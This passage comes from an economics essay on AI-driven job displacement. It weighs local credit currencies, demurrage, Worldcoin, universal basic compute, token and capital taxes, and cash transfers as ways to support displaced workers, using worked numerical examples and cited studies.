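Displacement could itself cause a shortage of money. Lietaer thought that each company might gain by cutting staff while the market for all of them shrank, since people without wages stop buying. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this effect. In its illustrative example, a firm saves 70 by replacing a worker paid 100 with a machine costing 30. The worker recovers 30 of the lost wage through another job or benefits, leaving a loss of 70. Half of that would have been spent on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales.

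A monopolist would bear that whole loss and take it into account. One of ten equal firms bears only 3.5 of it, so it replaces more workers than is good for the ten together. With very many firms, the industry automates twice as much as would maximise its joint profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects this.

If they are right, displaced workers do lack money, and this hurts companies too. But credits would not repair the damage, because the automating firms are the ones losing sales. The cook's 100 credits go to the plumber, and a firm that has to buy chips and electricity in euros has little reason to accept credits.

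There may also be no general shortage of spending. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2026) pointed out that investment in data centres and chips was adding to demand even as demand for coders fell. She said that higher unemployment in a productivity boom may not mean the economy has slack, so ordinary monetary policy might not reduce unemployment without raising inflation.

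This warning applies less to credits than to interest rates, because a credit network can direct spending to people who are idle. Lietaer argued that mutual credit would not cause inflation because its balances sum to zero. That argument is weak, since most ordinary bank deposits are also matched by loans, and bank lending can push up prices. His better argument was about spare capacity. A restaurant that takes credits when half its tables are empty has no need to raise its prices. Displaced cooks and plumbers are also spare capacity, but there may be no spare copper pipe or electricity for them to use.

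The American data don't settle whether workers face a slump or displacement by AI. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people take longer to find work, not because they lose jobs faster. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a job market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Its results are similar to Kaymak's when AI costs about as much as a person, because firms stop dismissing people and all the displacement happens through hiring. When AI is much cheaper, layoffs account for 59% of the lost jobs. Kaymak's result is consistent with the early stage of such a process, but also with a weak economy that happened to hit exposed occupations hardest.

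In the simulation, the effect of AI on unemployment also depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If they buy far more, firms expand and AI adds almost nothing to unemployment, but if they buy only a little more, it adds 7.2 percentage points.

Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, doubts that AI will cause persistent mass unemployment and expects recessions to remain the main driver of the unemployment rate. If so, networks designed for slumps would still be useful, and many displaced people would need help between jobs rather than for decades.

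### What credits cannot buy

Lietaer illustrates mutual credit with a woman called Amy, who joins a local exchange network. She has her car tuned for 30 "green dollars" plus $20 in cash for spark plugs, and sees a dentist for 50 green dollars plus $10 in cash. She gets $110 worth of goods and services for $30 in cash, and earns back half of the 80 green dollars by selling bread and vegetables. This is a good deal for someone with $30, but cash still made up 27% of the cost, even though Amy picked these purchases because the network offered them.

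A whole household budget is harder to cover. Suppose a household spends 2,000 euros a month, and 60% of it goes on rent, energy, taxes and other things it must pay for in national money. Credits can cover at most the other 40%, or 800 euros. If the household loses its only wage, it will be 1,200 euros short each month even if credits cover everything they can.

Cheap machines would lower that ceiling. If they cut the price of everything in the 800 euros to a tenth, the household could buy it all for 80. Its total budget would fall to 1,280 euros, and credits could replace only that 80, or about 6%.

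Credits might buy more than neighbours' services if some businesses accepted them. Lietaer describes a Minneapolis scheme that combined dollars and a local currency on one card. A cinema could accept the local currency for up to 90% of a matinee ticket, because one more viewer costs it nothing. A restaurant could accept it for half the bill before 7 p.m. The dollar part was meant to cover any extra cost of the sale. By the same logic, a landlord might accept credits for an empty flat, but would not if tenants were queuing for it.

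### A floor under living standards

A local currency looks more promising if AI displaces so many people that they have no other use for their time. They could still cook, build and teach for one another, however good the machines became. If they produced as much as they do now, they would be no poorer.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) makes this argument precise for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which computers can do all valuable work. Suppose a small group of workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, moves to a "no-AGI zone" and works as before, each producing the 50 they earned before AGI. If the outside economy was paying them only 40 each, the move would raise total output by 10 per person. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so this gain is impossible, and average pay outside the zone must be at least 50.

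This result sets a floor under total wages, but cooks can still lose if other workers gain more than the cooks lose. It also means nobody needs to build the zone, because work outside it already pays at least as well on average. A second currency would matter only where real markets work less well than the model assumes, for instance because people with useful skills cannot get money to pay one another.

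Other economists are optimistic about wages even without a zone. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) shows that, under plausible assumptions, new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that further automation should raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, even as workers' share of output falls. Workers in particular occupations could still suffer large losses while average wages rise.

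People may also keep buying some services because a person provides them. Restrepo expects that people could keep working in hospitality and live performance, though for wages no higher than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that total income from work can collapse while average pay in the remaining human jobs stays high or even rises. That pay would help only the people who hold those jobs, and there may be few of them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer than before the car.

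Care is the most promising field for credits, because many people would rather have a neighbour's company than a machine's. Lietaer reports that Elderplan, a health insurer in Brooklyn, let older members pay a quarter of their premiums in time credits. The 125 participants in its care bank gave about 800 hours of help a month. That is 6.4 hours each, which is valuable but far less than the hours of a regular job.

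Lasting displacement would also remove one common reason for these networks to shrink. Members of Argentina's barter clubs could go back to earning pesos when the economy recovered. A cook whose trade no longer pays doesn't have that option, so he has more reason to stay. But the members who can still earn euros will probably leave first, and they may be the ones whose work the others most want.

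### Land, energy and tools

Restrepo's floor depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is scarce too, people in the zone have to outbid the AI economy for it. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, works out what could happen with a standard production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Suppose output is Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where A is technology, L is labour (human or machine), K is capital and W is land. Let a, b and c be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose AI multiplies both labour and capital by 100 while land stays the same. Output rises 63-fold (100^0.9), but 100 times as much labour is producing it, so wages fall by 37%. Land rents rise 63-fold, so a plot that used to rent for one day's wages a year now rents for 100 days' wages.

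Better technology could more than make up for the fall in wages, but in this model it raises rents in the same proportion as wages, so the plot still costs 100 days of work. Restrepo replies that the combined income from labour and land would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. But a cook who rents a flat owns no land, so the floor would be much firmer for villagers who own their houses and fields than for tenants in a city.

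Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. His estimate covers only wages, and he expects that people could live on dividends, benefits or charity. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, is less sure which way wages will go. If technology improves evenly, wages are certain to fall only when machines replace people perfectly and natural resources limit production. Owners of natural resources receive a fairly small share of output today, so Trammell thinks the resource limit looks weak for now.

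But Trammell sees another danger, which could keep displaced workers from carrying on as before. If production by robots alone improves fastest, investors will move their capital there, and only the most necessary tools for human workers will remain worth making. The plumber's old productivity depended on a van, a pipe cutter and a wholesaler with the right valve in stock. A group of displaced people would have to make those things themselves or buy them from an economy with little reason to produce them.

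AI systems may even compete for resources without serving any human customer. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider a late stage in which such systems absorb a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that people could keep well-paid work if AI faced constraints that humans did not, such as limits on the energy and land available to data centres. A government that reserved farmland and electricity for people would protect the floor whether they paid one another in credits or in euros.

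### Credits as a barrier against machines

The cook and the plumber don't strictly need credits, because they could pass one borrowed 100-euro note back and forth. In a slump, nobody may be willing to lend them the note, and the ledger solves that problem. After displacement by AI, the plumber can use the note to buy a machine-cooked dinner for 10 euros instead of paying the cook, and keep 90. Credits prevent this because the machine's owner won't take them. In effect they work like a tariff, although Lietaer himself warned Europe against protecting itself from the new technology.

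Households give up time for this protection. Suppose a displaced household swaps one day's work a week with other households, and each day saves it 10 euros on machine services. Over a year, it works 52 days to save 520 euros. If it were given 520 euros instead, it could buy the same dinners and repairs and have those 52 days free.

The comparison treats work only as a burden, but many people would rather be useful to a neighbour than idle. Lietaer notes that people join these networks freely, so they must get something in return for the nuisance of handling two currencies. That is a sufficient answer for members who value the company or want to keep up a skill. But when joining is voluntary, anyone with 10 euros to spare can still hire the machine instead. A rule against this would keep the plumber in work by making some of the poorest households give up a day for something everyone else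 can buy for 10 euros.

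## Whether a second currency can redistribute the gains from AI

Credits could keep a displaced cook and a displaced plumber trading with each other, but the owner of the machine that replaced them would pay them nothing. Much of what AI earns goes to shareholders of AI and chip companies and to the owners of data centres. Some employees also do very well. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, puts the number of employees at 4,000, so their stock compensation totals about $6 billion. Users gain from cheaper services. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.

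Displaced workers already benefit as customers from cheaper services, whichever currency they use. The gains that go to profits, rents and high salaries are harder to redistribute. A second currency can do so only if the people who receive those gains pay a charge on the currency or accept it in exchange for something valuable.

### Demurrage as a tax

A holding charge does raise money, and the sum is easy to work out:

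revenue = yearly charge × average stock held

With 8,000 schillings in circulation, the usual figure, Wörgl's stamps could raise at most 960 schillings a year. The proceeds went to the town's poor fund, and September notes that 200 of the town's 350 unemployed residents received no benefits. Divided among those 200, the money would have given each person 4.80 schillings a year, less than the unemployment fund's subsidy for two days of a relief worker's labor.

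Faster circulation does not raise more revenue from the stamp charge, because whoever holds a note on stamp day pays 1% of its value no matter how many times it was spent that month. If people spend early to avoid the charge, the town needs fewer notes in circulation and collects less.

Now take a modern town where residents would hold an average of 1,000 units each if there were no charge. That is generous, since Ithaca's Hours came to only a few dollars per resident. A 12% charge on 1,000 units would raise 120 a year, or 10 a month. But people would respond by holding less. If each percentage point of the charge reduced the average holding by 25 units, the results would be:

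| Yearly charge | Average holding | Revenue per resident per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 12% | 700 | 84 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |
| 30% | 250 | 75 |

On these assumptions, the town can collect at most 100 a year per resident, but a basic income of 1,000 a month would cost 12,000 a year per resident.

The charge also falls on the wrong people. If a displaced worker with no savings and an investor with 10 million euros in AI shares each hold 1,000 units, a 12% charge takes 120 from each and leaves the investor's shares untouched. If the town divides the proceeds equally, both get their 120 back and nothing is redistributed. The investor can also avoid the charge by paying for everything in euros, while a worker who receives income in local notes has to hold them at least until the next shopping trip.

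### Charging national money, or all liquid wealth

Gesell wanted to charge people for holding the national currency, which would raise far more than the same charge on a local currency. Americans hold more than $20 trillion in cash, bank deposits and similar accounts. If nobody changed their behaviour, Gesell's 5.2% charge on $20 trillion would raise about $1 trillion a year, or roughly $3,000 per resident.

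If the government charged people for holding money, many would move their savings into other assets. Some would switch to close substitutes for money, as Keynes warned. Today these include short-term government bonds. Others would buy shares. The sellers would then hold the money and pay the charge, so the government would still collect it, but the extra demand would push share prices up. The charge could therefore make the owners of AI companies richer.

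A 5.2% annual charge on bank deposits would miss most of the wealth of people with large holdings of AI shares. A pensioner with 50,000 euros in the bank and no shares would pay 2,600 euros a year, the same as an investor with 50,000 in the bank and 10 million in AI shares. If the government instead charged 2% a year on all liquid wealth, including listed shares, the pensioner would pay 1,000 euros and the investor 201,000.

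This version does reach the gains from AI, though investors could reduce their bills by buying property, moving abroad or keeping their companies off the stock market, since a founder's stake would not be charged until the company was listed. However, a 2% charge on shares and deposits is a wealth tax. The government could collect it without a second currency and pay out the proceeds in ordinary money.

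### What the issuer gains

Like demurrage, seigniorage is limited by how much of the currency people are willing to hold. If the 10,000 residents of a town will each hold 100 units, the town can create a million units and spend them once. After that, if it adds units faster than residents want to hold more, the currency loses value.

Suppose a town increases the stock of its local currency by 12% a year to pay for handouts, and each resident wants to hold 1,000 euros' worth. If trade is not growing, prices in the currency rise by about 12% a year, so each resident loses roughly 120 euros' worth of purchasing power annually. A 12% annual holding charge on the same balance would take about as much.

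A central bank can do more. Varoufakis (2025), the economist and former Greek finance minister, proposes a "monetary commons", in which everyone would have an account for public digital money and receive part of the gain from issuing it. He calculates that if $6.6 trillion moved from American banks into these accounts, the Federal Reserve could credit residents with $213 trillion without changing the money supply. That estimate is far too high, since all the deposits in American banks come to less than a tenth of it.

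Interest would be a more realistic source. If the Federal Reserve paid no interest on the $6.6 trillion and earned 4% on the assets behind it, it would make $264 billion a year, or nearly $800 per resident. That would be a useful dividend, but account holders would pay for it by giving up interest, and banks would pay for it by losing cheap deposits. AI companies would contribute only to the extent that they kept money in the accounts.

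### Twin Money and the bill for redemption

A government could give everyone 1,000 units of a new currency each month without waiting for demurrage to raise any revenue. How much that is worth depends on the exchange rule:

| Exchange rule | What 1,000 units buy | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Redeemable at par | 1,000 euros' worth of goods | Whoever funds the redemptions |
| Floating | Whatever the market price allows | Recipients, through the discount |
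| Not exchangeable | Only what members offer for it | Members who supply the goods |

Massó (2026), in *Designing monetary infrastructures for the common good*, proposes a redeemable currency called Twin Money. It would pay people for work the market leaves unpaid, such as caring for relatives or restoring the local environment. The state certifies the work and credits the person with units worth one euro each. Only that person can spend them, and they cease to exist once spent. A shop that accepts them pays its taxes in euros on all its sales, and the state then exchanges the shop's remaining Twin Money for euros.

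Massó says that the money comes from certified work, not from tax revenue. The work may well be worth paying for, but it does not produce the euros owed to shops. Say a carer spends 800 units a month at a supermarket and the state gets 150 euros back in tax on the sales. The state still has to find 650 euros, and a country in the eurozone cannot create them. For a million carers, that is 7.8 billion euros a year, which must come from other taxes or borrowing.

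Twin Money would let people outside the job market earn an income as carers, and they would get full value for it at the shop, unlike the Chicago teachers who were paid in tax warrants. But the state could pay the same carers in euros for about the same cost, and they could then save some of the money or give it to their children. Twin Money also would not keep spending local, because each unit disappears after one purchase.

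### Worldcoin and the floating price

If the issuer lets the price float, it doesn't have to fund redemptions. Suppose 10,000 people receive 1,000 units each month and sell them all, and buyers are willing to spend a total of 3 million euros. Each unit sells for 30 cents, so each person gets 300 euros. Doubling the grant would halve the price to 15 cents and leave everyone with the same 300 euros.

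Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that Sam Altman co-founded, planned to give everyone whose irises it scanned recurring grants of tokens as a basic income, because AI might put them out of work (Weiss, 2023). The scans are meant to stop anyone from registering twice. By July 2023 it had scanned just over 2 million people, and those outside the United States each received 25 tokens.

The price peaked at $11.82 in March 2024 and has since fallen to around $0.25, according to Coinlive, so the value of the 25 tokens fell from $295 to about $6. Recipients who sold near the peak gained at the buyers' expense. The foundation behind the project also raised about $65 million by selling some 239 million tokens for an average of roughly 27 cents each.

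In a conversation on OpenAI's forum, a representative of the project said its aim was to share the "upside of AI with all of humanity". But the token has no financial connection to the AI industry. It gives its holders no claim on the profits of OpenAI or any other AI company, and its price collapsed while the industry was booming.

### Hornborg's money for local goods

When a local currency can't be exchanged for national currency, its value comes entirely from what members sell for it, and landlords and AI companies can choose not to join. If members offer an average of 200 euros' worth of goods per person each month, that is all they can buy on average, whether each receives 1,000 units or 10,000.

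Hornborg (2017), in *How to turn an ocean liner*, proposes something close to this, though with limited exchange into ordinary money. The state would give every resident enough of a second currency each month for a basic existence. People could spend it only on goods and services produced nearby, perhaps within 20 kilometres in a fertile farming area or 50 in a city. Trade in it would be untaxed, and businesses could convert some of their takings at a rate the authorities set. Hornborg, a professor of human ecology, mainly wants to reduce long-distance transport and protect people from global markets.

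He expects savings on health care, roads and environmental protection to cover much of the cost. Until then, the state could pay part of its pensions and unemployment benefits in the new currency. If a displaced worker's benefit changes from 1,000 euros to 600 euros and 400 local units, and shops exchange half of the units at 80% of face value, the state pays out 160 euros and saves 240. The worker cannot use the 400 units to pay a distant creditor, and the shops lose 40 euros on the exchange, while shareholders in AI companies pay nothing.

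If residents received the 400 units on top of their benefits, they would be better off, but the state would have to find the 160 euros. It would also lose tax whenever people used local units for purchases they would otherwise have made in euros.

The proposal would probably protect local trade well. A farmer near the town would gain customers who now buy imported vegetables, and a displaced worker might find work on the farm. An AI service running in a distant data centre could not take the currency. But a local bookkeeper who used that service probably could, since Hornborg accepts that the authorities could not realistically police the use of distant inputs. He also acknowledges that city dwellers would face a particular challenge, because less food grows near them.

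### Tax credits under another name

*Introducing the LUD* (DeVaul, 2023) proposes that an American city regularly give all its residents a currency, the Local UBI Dollar (LUD), that has a floating price and is accepted for taxes. A business could pay a $100 city fee with 85 LUD, so it would have reason to accept LUD from customers and would pay up to about $1.18 for each one (100 / 85).

Suppose the city collects $1,000 a year in taxes and fees per resident. Taxpayers can then use at most 850 LUD per resident each year, or about 71 a month. If they used that much, the city would collect no dollars. DeVaul suggests that monthly payments worth $500 to $1,500 would do considerable good. Even 500 LUD a month is 6,000 a year, about seven times what taxpayers could use.

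DeVaul replies that the dollar's total value isn't limited to what Americans owe in tax, because people also value it for other reasons. That is true of the stock of dollars, but the city keeps adding to the stock of LUD. It hands out 6,000 LUD per resident every year and takes back at most 850. After five years, more than 25,000 LUD would be outstanding for every resident, and the currency's price would surely have collapsed long before then.

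DeVaul also expects the market to stabilise itself, because a cheaper LUD is a more attractive way to pay tax. At 50 cents per LUD, a business can settle a $100 tax bill for $42.50. This supports the price, but the city gives up $100 in tax for a resident to receive $42.50, and the business keeps the other $57.50. Atlantic City's hotels profited from discounted scrip in the same way.

The LUD could still be useful in a small amount. DeVaul accepts that it is in effect a transferable tax credit, and it would let a city share a tax cut with residents too poor to owe much tax. The city would need enough dollars to cover the tax cut.

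A national government could try the same thing with AI companies. Suppose the companies owe 1 billion euros in tax. The government gives residents 400 million credits, which they spend on AI services, and lets the companies use the credits to pay tax at one euro each:

| Million euros | No credits | Credits | Credits and a higher tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the companies owe | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
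| Tax they pay in credits | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Tax they pay in euros | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |

With credits alone, the treasury is 400 million euros short and the companies have lost nothing, since each credit they accept saves them a euro of tax. If a service that sells for one euro costs 10 cents to provide, they even gain 90 cents on every extra sale the credits bring in. The companies contribute only in the last column, where the government has raised their tax bill by 400 million. It could have collected that money in euros and paid it to residents, who could then have spent it on rent.

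### One money for houses, another for ideas

Some writers want two currencies because AI makes digital work cheap while land and energy stay scarce. Emad Mostaque, an AI entrepreneur, proposes this in his book *The Last Economy*, which he discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*. The most detailed version is *Designing the Dual Currency*, an online design document. People would buy housing, food and energy with Foundation Coins, which keep their value. They would earn Culture Credits by teaching, mentoring or volunteering, and spend them on tutoring, design and similar services. The credits would lose 8% to 15% of their value a year. The document now rejects an earlier rate of 2% a week, or about 65% a year, as too fast.

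The proposal aims to stop people who make fortunes in the digital economy from bidding up house prices. That works only if credits are difficult to exchange for coins, which would also stop a displaced translator who earns credits by tutoring from buying food. The proposal allows exchange within a band, for example between 5 and 20 credits per coin. A tutor earning 1,000 credits a month would get 200 coins at one end of the band and 50 at the other. If the price reached the edge of the band, a council would suspend exchange while it deliberated, possibly when many people needed to sell.

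Credits would probably be a fairly weak currency. *Designing the Dual Currency* warns that everyone has a reason to sell credits because they decay, and that people have less reason to buy them because AI offers tutoring and design for very little. Displaced workers would get these credits, while the owners of land, chips and power stations would earn coins, which do not decay.

The document acknowledges its gaps, including that no experiment has tested whether separate currencies hold down housing prices. Its claim that Wörgl's certificates eliminated unemployment is less careful. The pilot it suggests, with 500 people and 20 to 30 businesses, might well encourage members to help one another. But it would not bring in a share of anyone's AI profits, because its coins would represent dollars or euros that members had paid in themselves.

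Mostaque has also proposed a Foundation Coin more like Bitcoin. According to notes on a podcast, *Moonshots EP 184* (2025), there would be 21 million coins, and their sale would fund computing power for cancer research and other public purposes. The organisations that create the coins would compete by giving people free basic AI. The public would benefit, but the money would come from the coins' buyers, who would presumably hope to resell at a profit, and no AI company would have to buy any.

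### A share of the world's compute

Sam Altman's idea would distribute something closer to the assets that produce the gains. In 2024, as TechSpot reported, he wondered whether "universal basic compute" might replace basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power to use, resell or donate. In 2025 he suggested dividing part of the world's AI capacity equally among all people, according to Harvey's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (2025). Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes him proposing a trillion tokens for each person. These tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes, not units of a cryptocurrency.

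Suppose all the AI compute in the world rents for $1 trillion a year, and governments require its owners to hand over a fifth. That share would be worth $200 billion a year, or $25 for each of 8 billion people. If only Americans shared it, each would get almost $600. This would in effect be a tax collected in computing time, and it would be redistribution because the owners would lose $200 billion in rent.

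The next question is whether the credits would keep their value as AI gets cheaper, and that depends on what they promise. Suppose that over a year the price of a given AI task falls to a tenth while people use twenty times as much AI, so total spending doubles. Credits worth $100 at the start would then change as follows:

| What the credit promises | Value after a year |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of tokens from the same model | $10 |
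| A fixed number of hours on a particular chip | $100 if the chip's rent holds |
| A fixed dollar amount of one company's services | $100, at whatever prices the company sets |
| A fixed share of all AI capacity | $200 if rents rise with spending |

A fixed number of tokens is the worst of these to save because the price of AI is falling so quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of matching the model GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell fortyfold a year. Across different tests and levels of performance, the yearly fall ranged from ninefold to 900-fold. Other methods give slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a roughly threefold yearly fall in the cost of solving problems from one mathematics competition. Epoch AI has suggested that the decline could slow, partly because very small models may never be good at general tasks. Even a threefold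 fall takes away two-thirds of a credit's value in a year, compared with 12% for Wörgl's stamps.

At a price of $1 per million tokens, Altman's grant of a trillion tokens would be worth $1 million. If the price fell tenfold each year, the grant would be worth $1,000 after three years and $1 after six. Even on the first day, 8 billion such grants could not all sell for $1 million, because together they would cost $8,000 trillion, many times what the world produces in a year.

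Hours on a chip have held their value much better than a fixed amount of AI output. During a shortage in spring 2026, some customers renewed contracts for Nvidia's H100 chip at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Over the same period, AI output became so much cheaper that a claim on a fixed amount of it lost most of its value. The chip's rent could still fall sharply if the shortage ends or newer chips make it obsolete.

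CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, announced plans in August for futures contracts that let people fix the price of a month's rent of an H100 or the newer B200 in advance. The company's web page *The new currency for the AI economy* calls compute a currency, but traders also use futures to fix the price of oil, and people don't use oil as money. Demand for such contracts comes from firms worried about price changes. A household with a fixed rent has the same worry and far less money to absorb a fall in the price.

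Credits in dollars avoid that problem but depend on the company that issues them. In May 2026 Altman offered each of about 169 start-ups $2 million in credits for OpenAI's models (Briefs, *Sam Altman Just Offered Every YC Startup $2 Million In OpenAI Tokens*, 2026). The start-ups could not spend the credits on rent, and they had to give OpenAI a stake in return, which moved ownership towards the AI company. The credits also buy less if prices rise, and Tunguz (2026) found that some of the newest models cost more than their predecessors.

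The most promising version gives people credits for a fixed share of all AI computing capacity. The credits would pay best when demand for AI is strong, which may also be when AI is displacing the most workers, so they would act as a kind of insurance. This insurance could fail if AI became so cheap that total spending on it fell, because the credits would pay very little while AI continued to do the displaced workers' jobs. Altman suggests in *Three Observations* that making AI as cheap as possible might achieve the same goal as a compute budget. That would help people as users of AI, but it could also reduce what they earned from reselling their share.

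Some recipients would use the compute themselves, perhaps to start a business, but most displaced workers would probably need to sell it to pay their bills. Billions of people would then be selling small amounts of computing time to the same few thousand companies and paying somebody to arrange the sales. A government could instead auction the whole fifth at once and send everyone the proceeds. Anyone who wanted compute could then buy it.

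Altman has since widened the idea beyond compute. In April 2026 he said he no longer believed in basic income as strongly as before and wanted people to share in the gains, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. Weeks, a critic of the proposal, quotes him as favouring collective ownership "in compute or in equities", and objects that real redistribution requires legislation and progressive taxation. The objection seems right for compute at least, because unless a law obliges the owners to hand over capacity, they decide how much to give, on what terms and for how long.

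## Cash transfers paid from taxes

Governments already tax what owners earn, and they can pay the proceeds to displaced workers in national money. Workers can spend this money on anything, including rent, and nobody has to recruit shops to accept it. Who pays is also harder to hide, because a legislature has to vote on a tax.

Displaced workers may need cash transfers even if AI makes a country much richer. In a simulation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption by about 18%, but poor households with few skills may not share in the increase unless they own capital or receive transfers.

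### Taxing wages, spending and capital

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, which is awkward if wages are what AI takes away. Korinek and Lockwood work out the most that a tax on wages could raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the share of output that goes to workers, and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces hours by about 5%, and the formula gives these results:

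| Workers' share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 29% | 88% | 25% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

American governments collect about 25% of GDP in taxes of all kinds. If the workers' share fell below about 29%, even the harshest possible wage tax could not raise that much. Revenue in dollars might still grow if AI raised output fast enough, but it would shrink as a share of GDP.

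Korinek and Lockwood would then rely on taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. At a rate of 25%, it takes a fifth of whatever people spend (0.25 / 1.25), whether the money comes from a salary or from selling shares, so a retired founder still pays it. It also doesn't penalise saving, since somebody who waits ten years to spend the money pays the same rate.

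At high rates, though, more people would evade the tax or do things for themselves that they used to pay for. The tax also misses whatever the rich don't spend. An owner who earns $10 million, spends $1 million and reinvests the rest pays tax on only the $1 million. In the late stage that Korinek and Lockwood consider, AI systems and a few owners who already have all they want reinvest almost everything, so governments have to tax capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax each year takes a share of the AI capital equal to the rate at which people discount the future, and a common estimate of that rate is about 4%.

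Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, would tax capital much sooner. They expect that once software can do all essential work, the hardware it runs on will be the scarce resource, and the owners of chips and robots will collect nearly all income. Korinek and Lockwood object that taxing hardware discourages people from building it, which makes everyone poorer later.

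Both sides could agree on taxing rents, the profits above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. A company that would build a data centre for a 10% return but can earn 40% will still build it if the government takes part of the difference. But these may be the hardest profits to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that a country can tax the earnings of servers on its own soil, but that the income from owning the model can move abroad wherever the servers are. For a small country, losing that income seems a bigger obstacle than the tax's effect on investment.

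### A tax on tokens

Governments could tax the use of AI instead of trying to trace AI companies' profits. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI company owes 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer lives, even if the model runs elsewhere. Greece could therefore tax AI without having an AI company of its own.

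The cloud company that runs the model would do much of the collecting. It already records how much computing its clients use, so it could check the number of tokens an AI company reports. Irwin and colleagues propose three stages:

1. The cloud company tries to verify the count from outside, without seeing how the model works.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
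3. If that fails too, auditors inspect the model itself.

The first two stages don't work yet. The same text can break into different numbers of tokens, and models often produce hidden tokens while reasoning that outsiders can't count. But a tax set as a percentage of the bill, as in the 10-cent example, would hardly need a count, because tax offices already check invoices. Counting matters mainly for a fixed charge per token, which becomes a heavier tax as prices fall. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens is a 10% tax when a million tokens cost $1 and a 100% tax when they cost 10 cents.

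A more serious weakness is that Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use. They follow Korinek and Lockwood's advice to avoid taxing the tools of production, which makes sense if a consumption tax then applies to the finished product. But a firm that replaced its translators with a model would pay no token tax, while a student who asked the same model for help with an essay would. If American households spent $300 billion a year on AI services, a 10% tax would raise $30 billion, or less than $100 per resident.

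Extending the tax to businesses would bring in more revenue, but it would also raise the price of a useful input, and firms would pass some of the increase on to their customers. Some people who can barely afford AI would stop using it. Large firms could avoid the tax by running a freely available model on their own machines, where no cloud company could monitor their use. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding these firms through an international register of advanced chips, but that would be a large undertaking just to enforce a sales tax.

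Other countries might object as well. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs because most of the affected companies were American. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition of countries could resist such pressure better than one alone. Growiec and colleagues say the tax would help most in the early years, because they expect the share of income going to AI software, as opposed to hardware, to shrink towards zero.

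Electricity is easier to measure, since utilities already meter it. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax directly on data centres' electricity use. Even with an electricity tax, somebody has to decide what counts as AI, and companies can move their computing to places with lower taxes. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes have a political advantage because the US Senate can pass them by a simple majority, while most other laws on AI would need 60 votes out of 100.

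### What people do with cash

The largest study of how cash affects a whole local economy is *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022). It followed payments of about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya, in an experiment covering 653 villages. The researchers assigned the money to villages at random, so they could measure its effects on neighbours and shops as well as on recipients. The payments came to over 15% of the local economy's yearly output, enough to push up prices if local businesses had been unable to supply more.

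Recipients consumed more and owned more, households and firms that received nothing also gained, and prices barely rose. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of transfers added about $2.50 to the local economy. Korean counties use vouchers to keep spending local, but recipients in these villages could spend their cash anywhere, and their neighbours still benefited. This was probably because people bought much of what they needed nearby and local businesses had room to grow. In a commuter town with a supermarket, more of the money would leave the local economy at once.

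The main American trial shows what a regular payment does to work. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 others who got $50. The participants were between 21 and 40, and their households had earned about $29,900 a year on average. In the January 2026 revision of the paper, the results for those who got the larger payment were:

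- Their yearly income, leaving out the payments, was about $1,800 lower than in the comparison group.
- The share who were in work or looking for it was 4.1 percentage points lower.
- They worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about as much.

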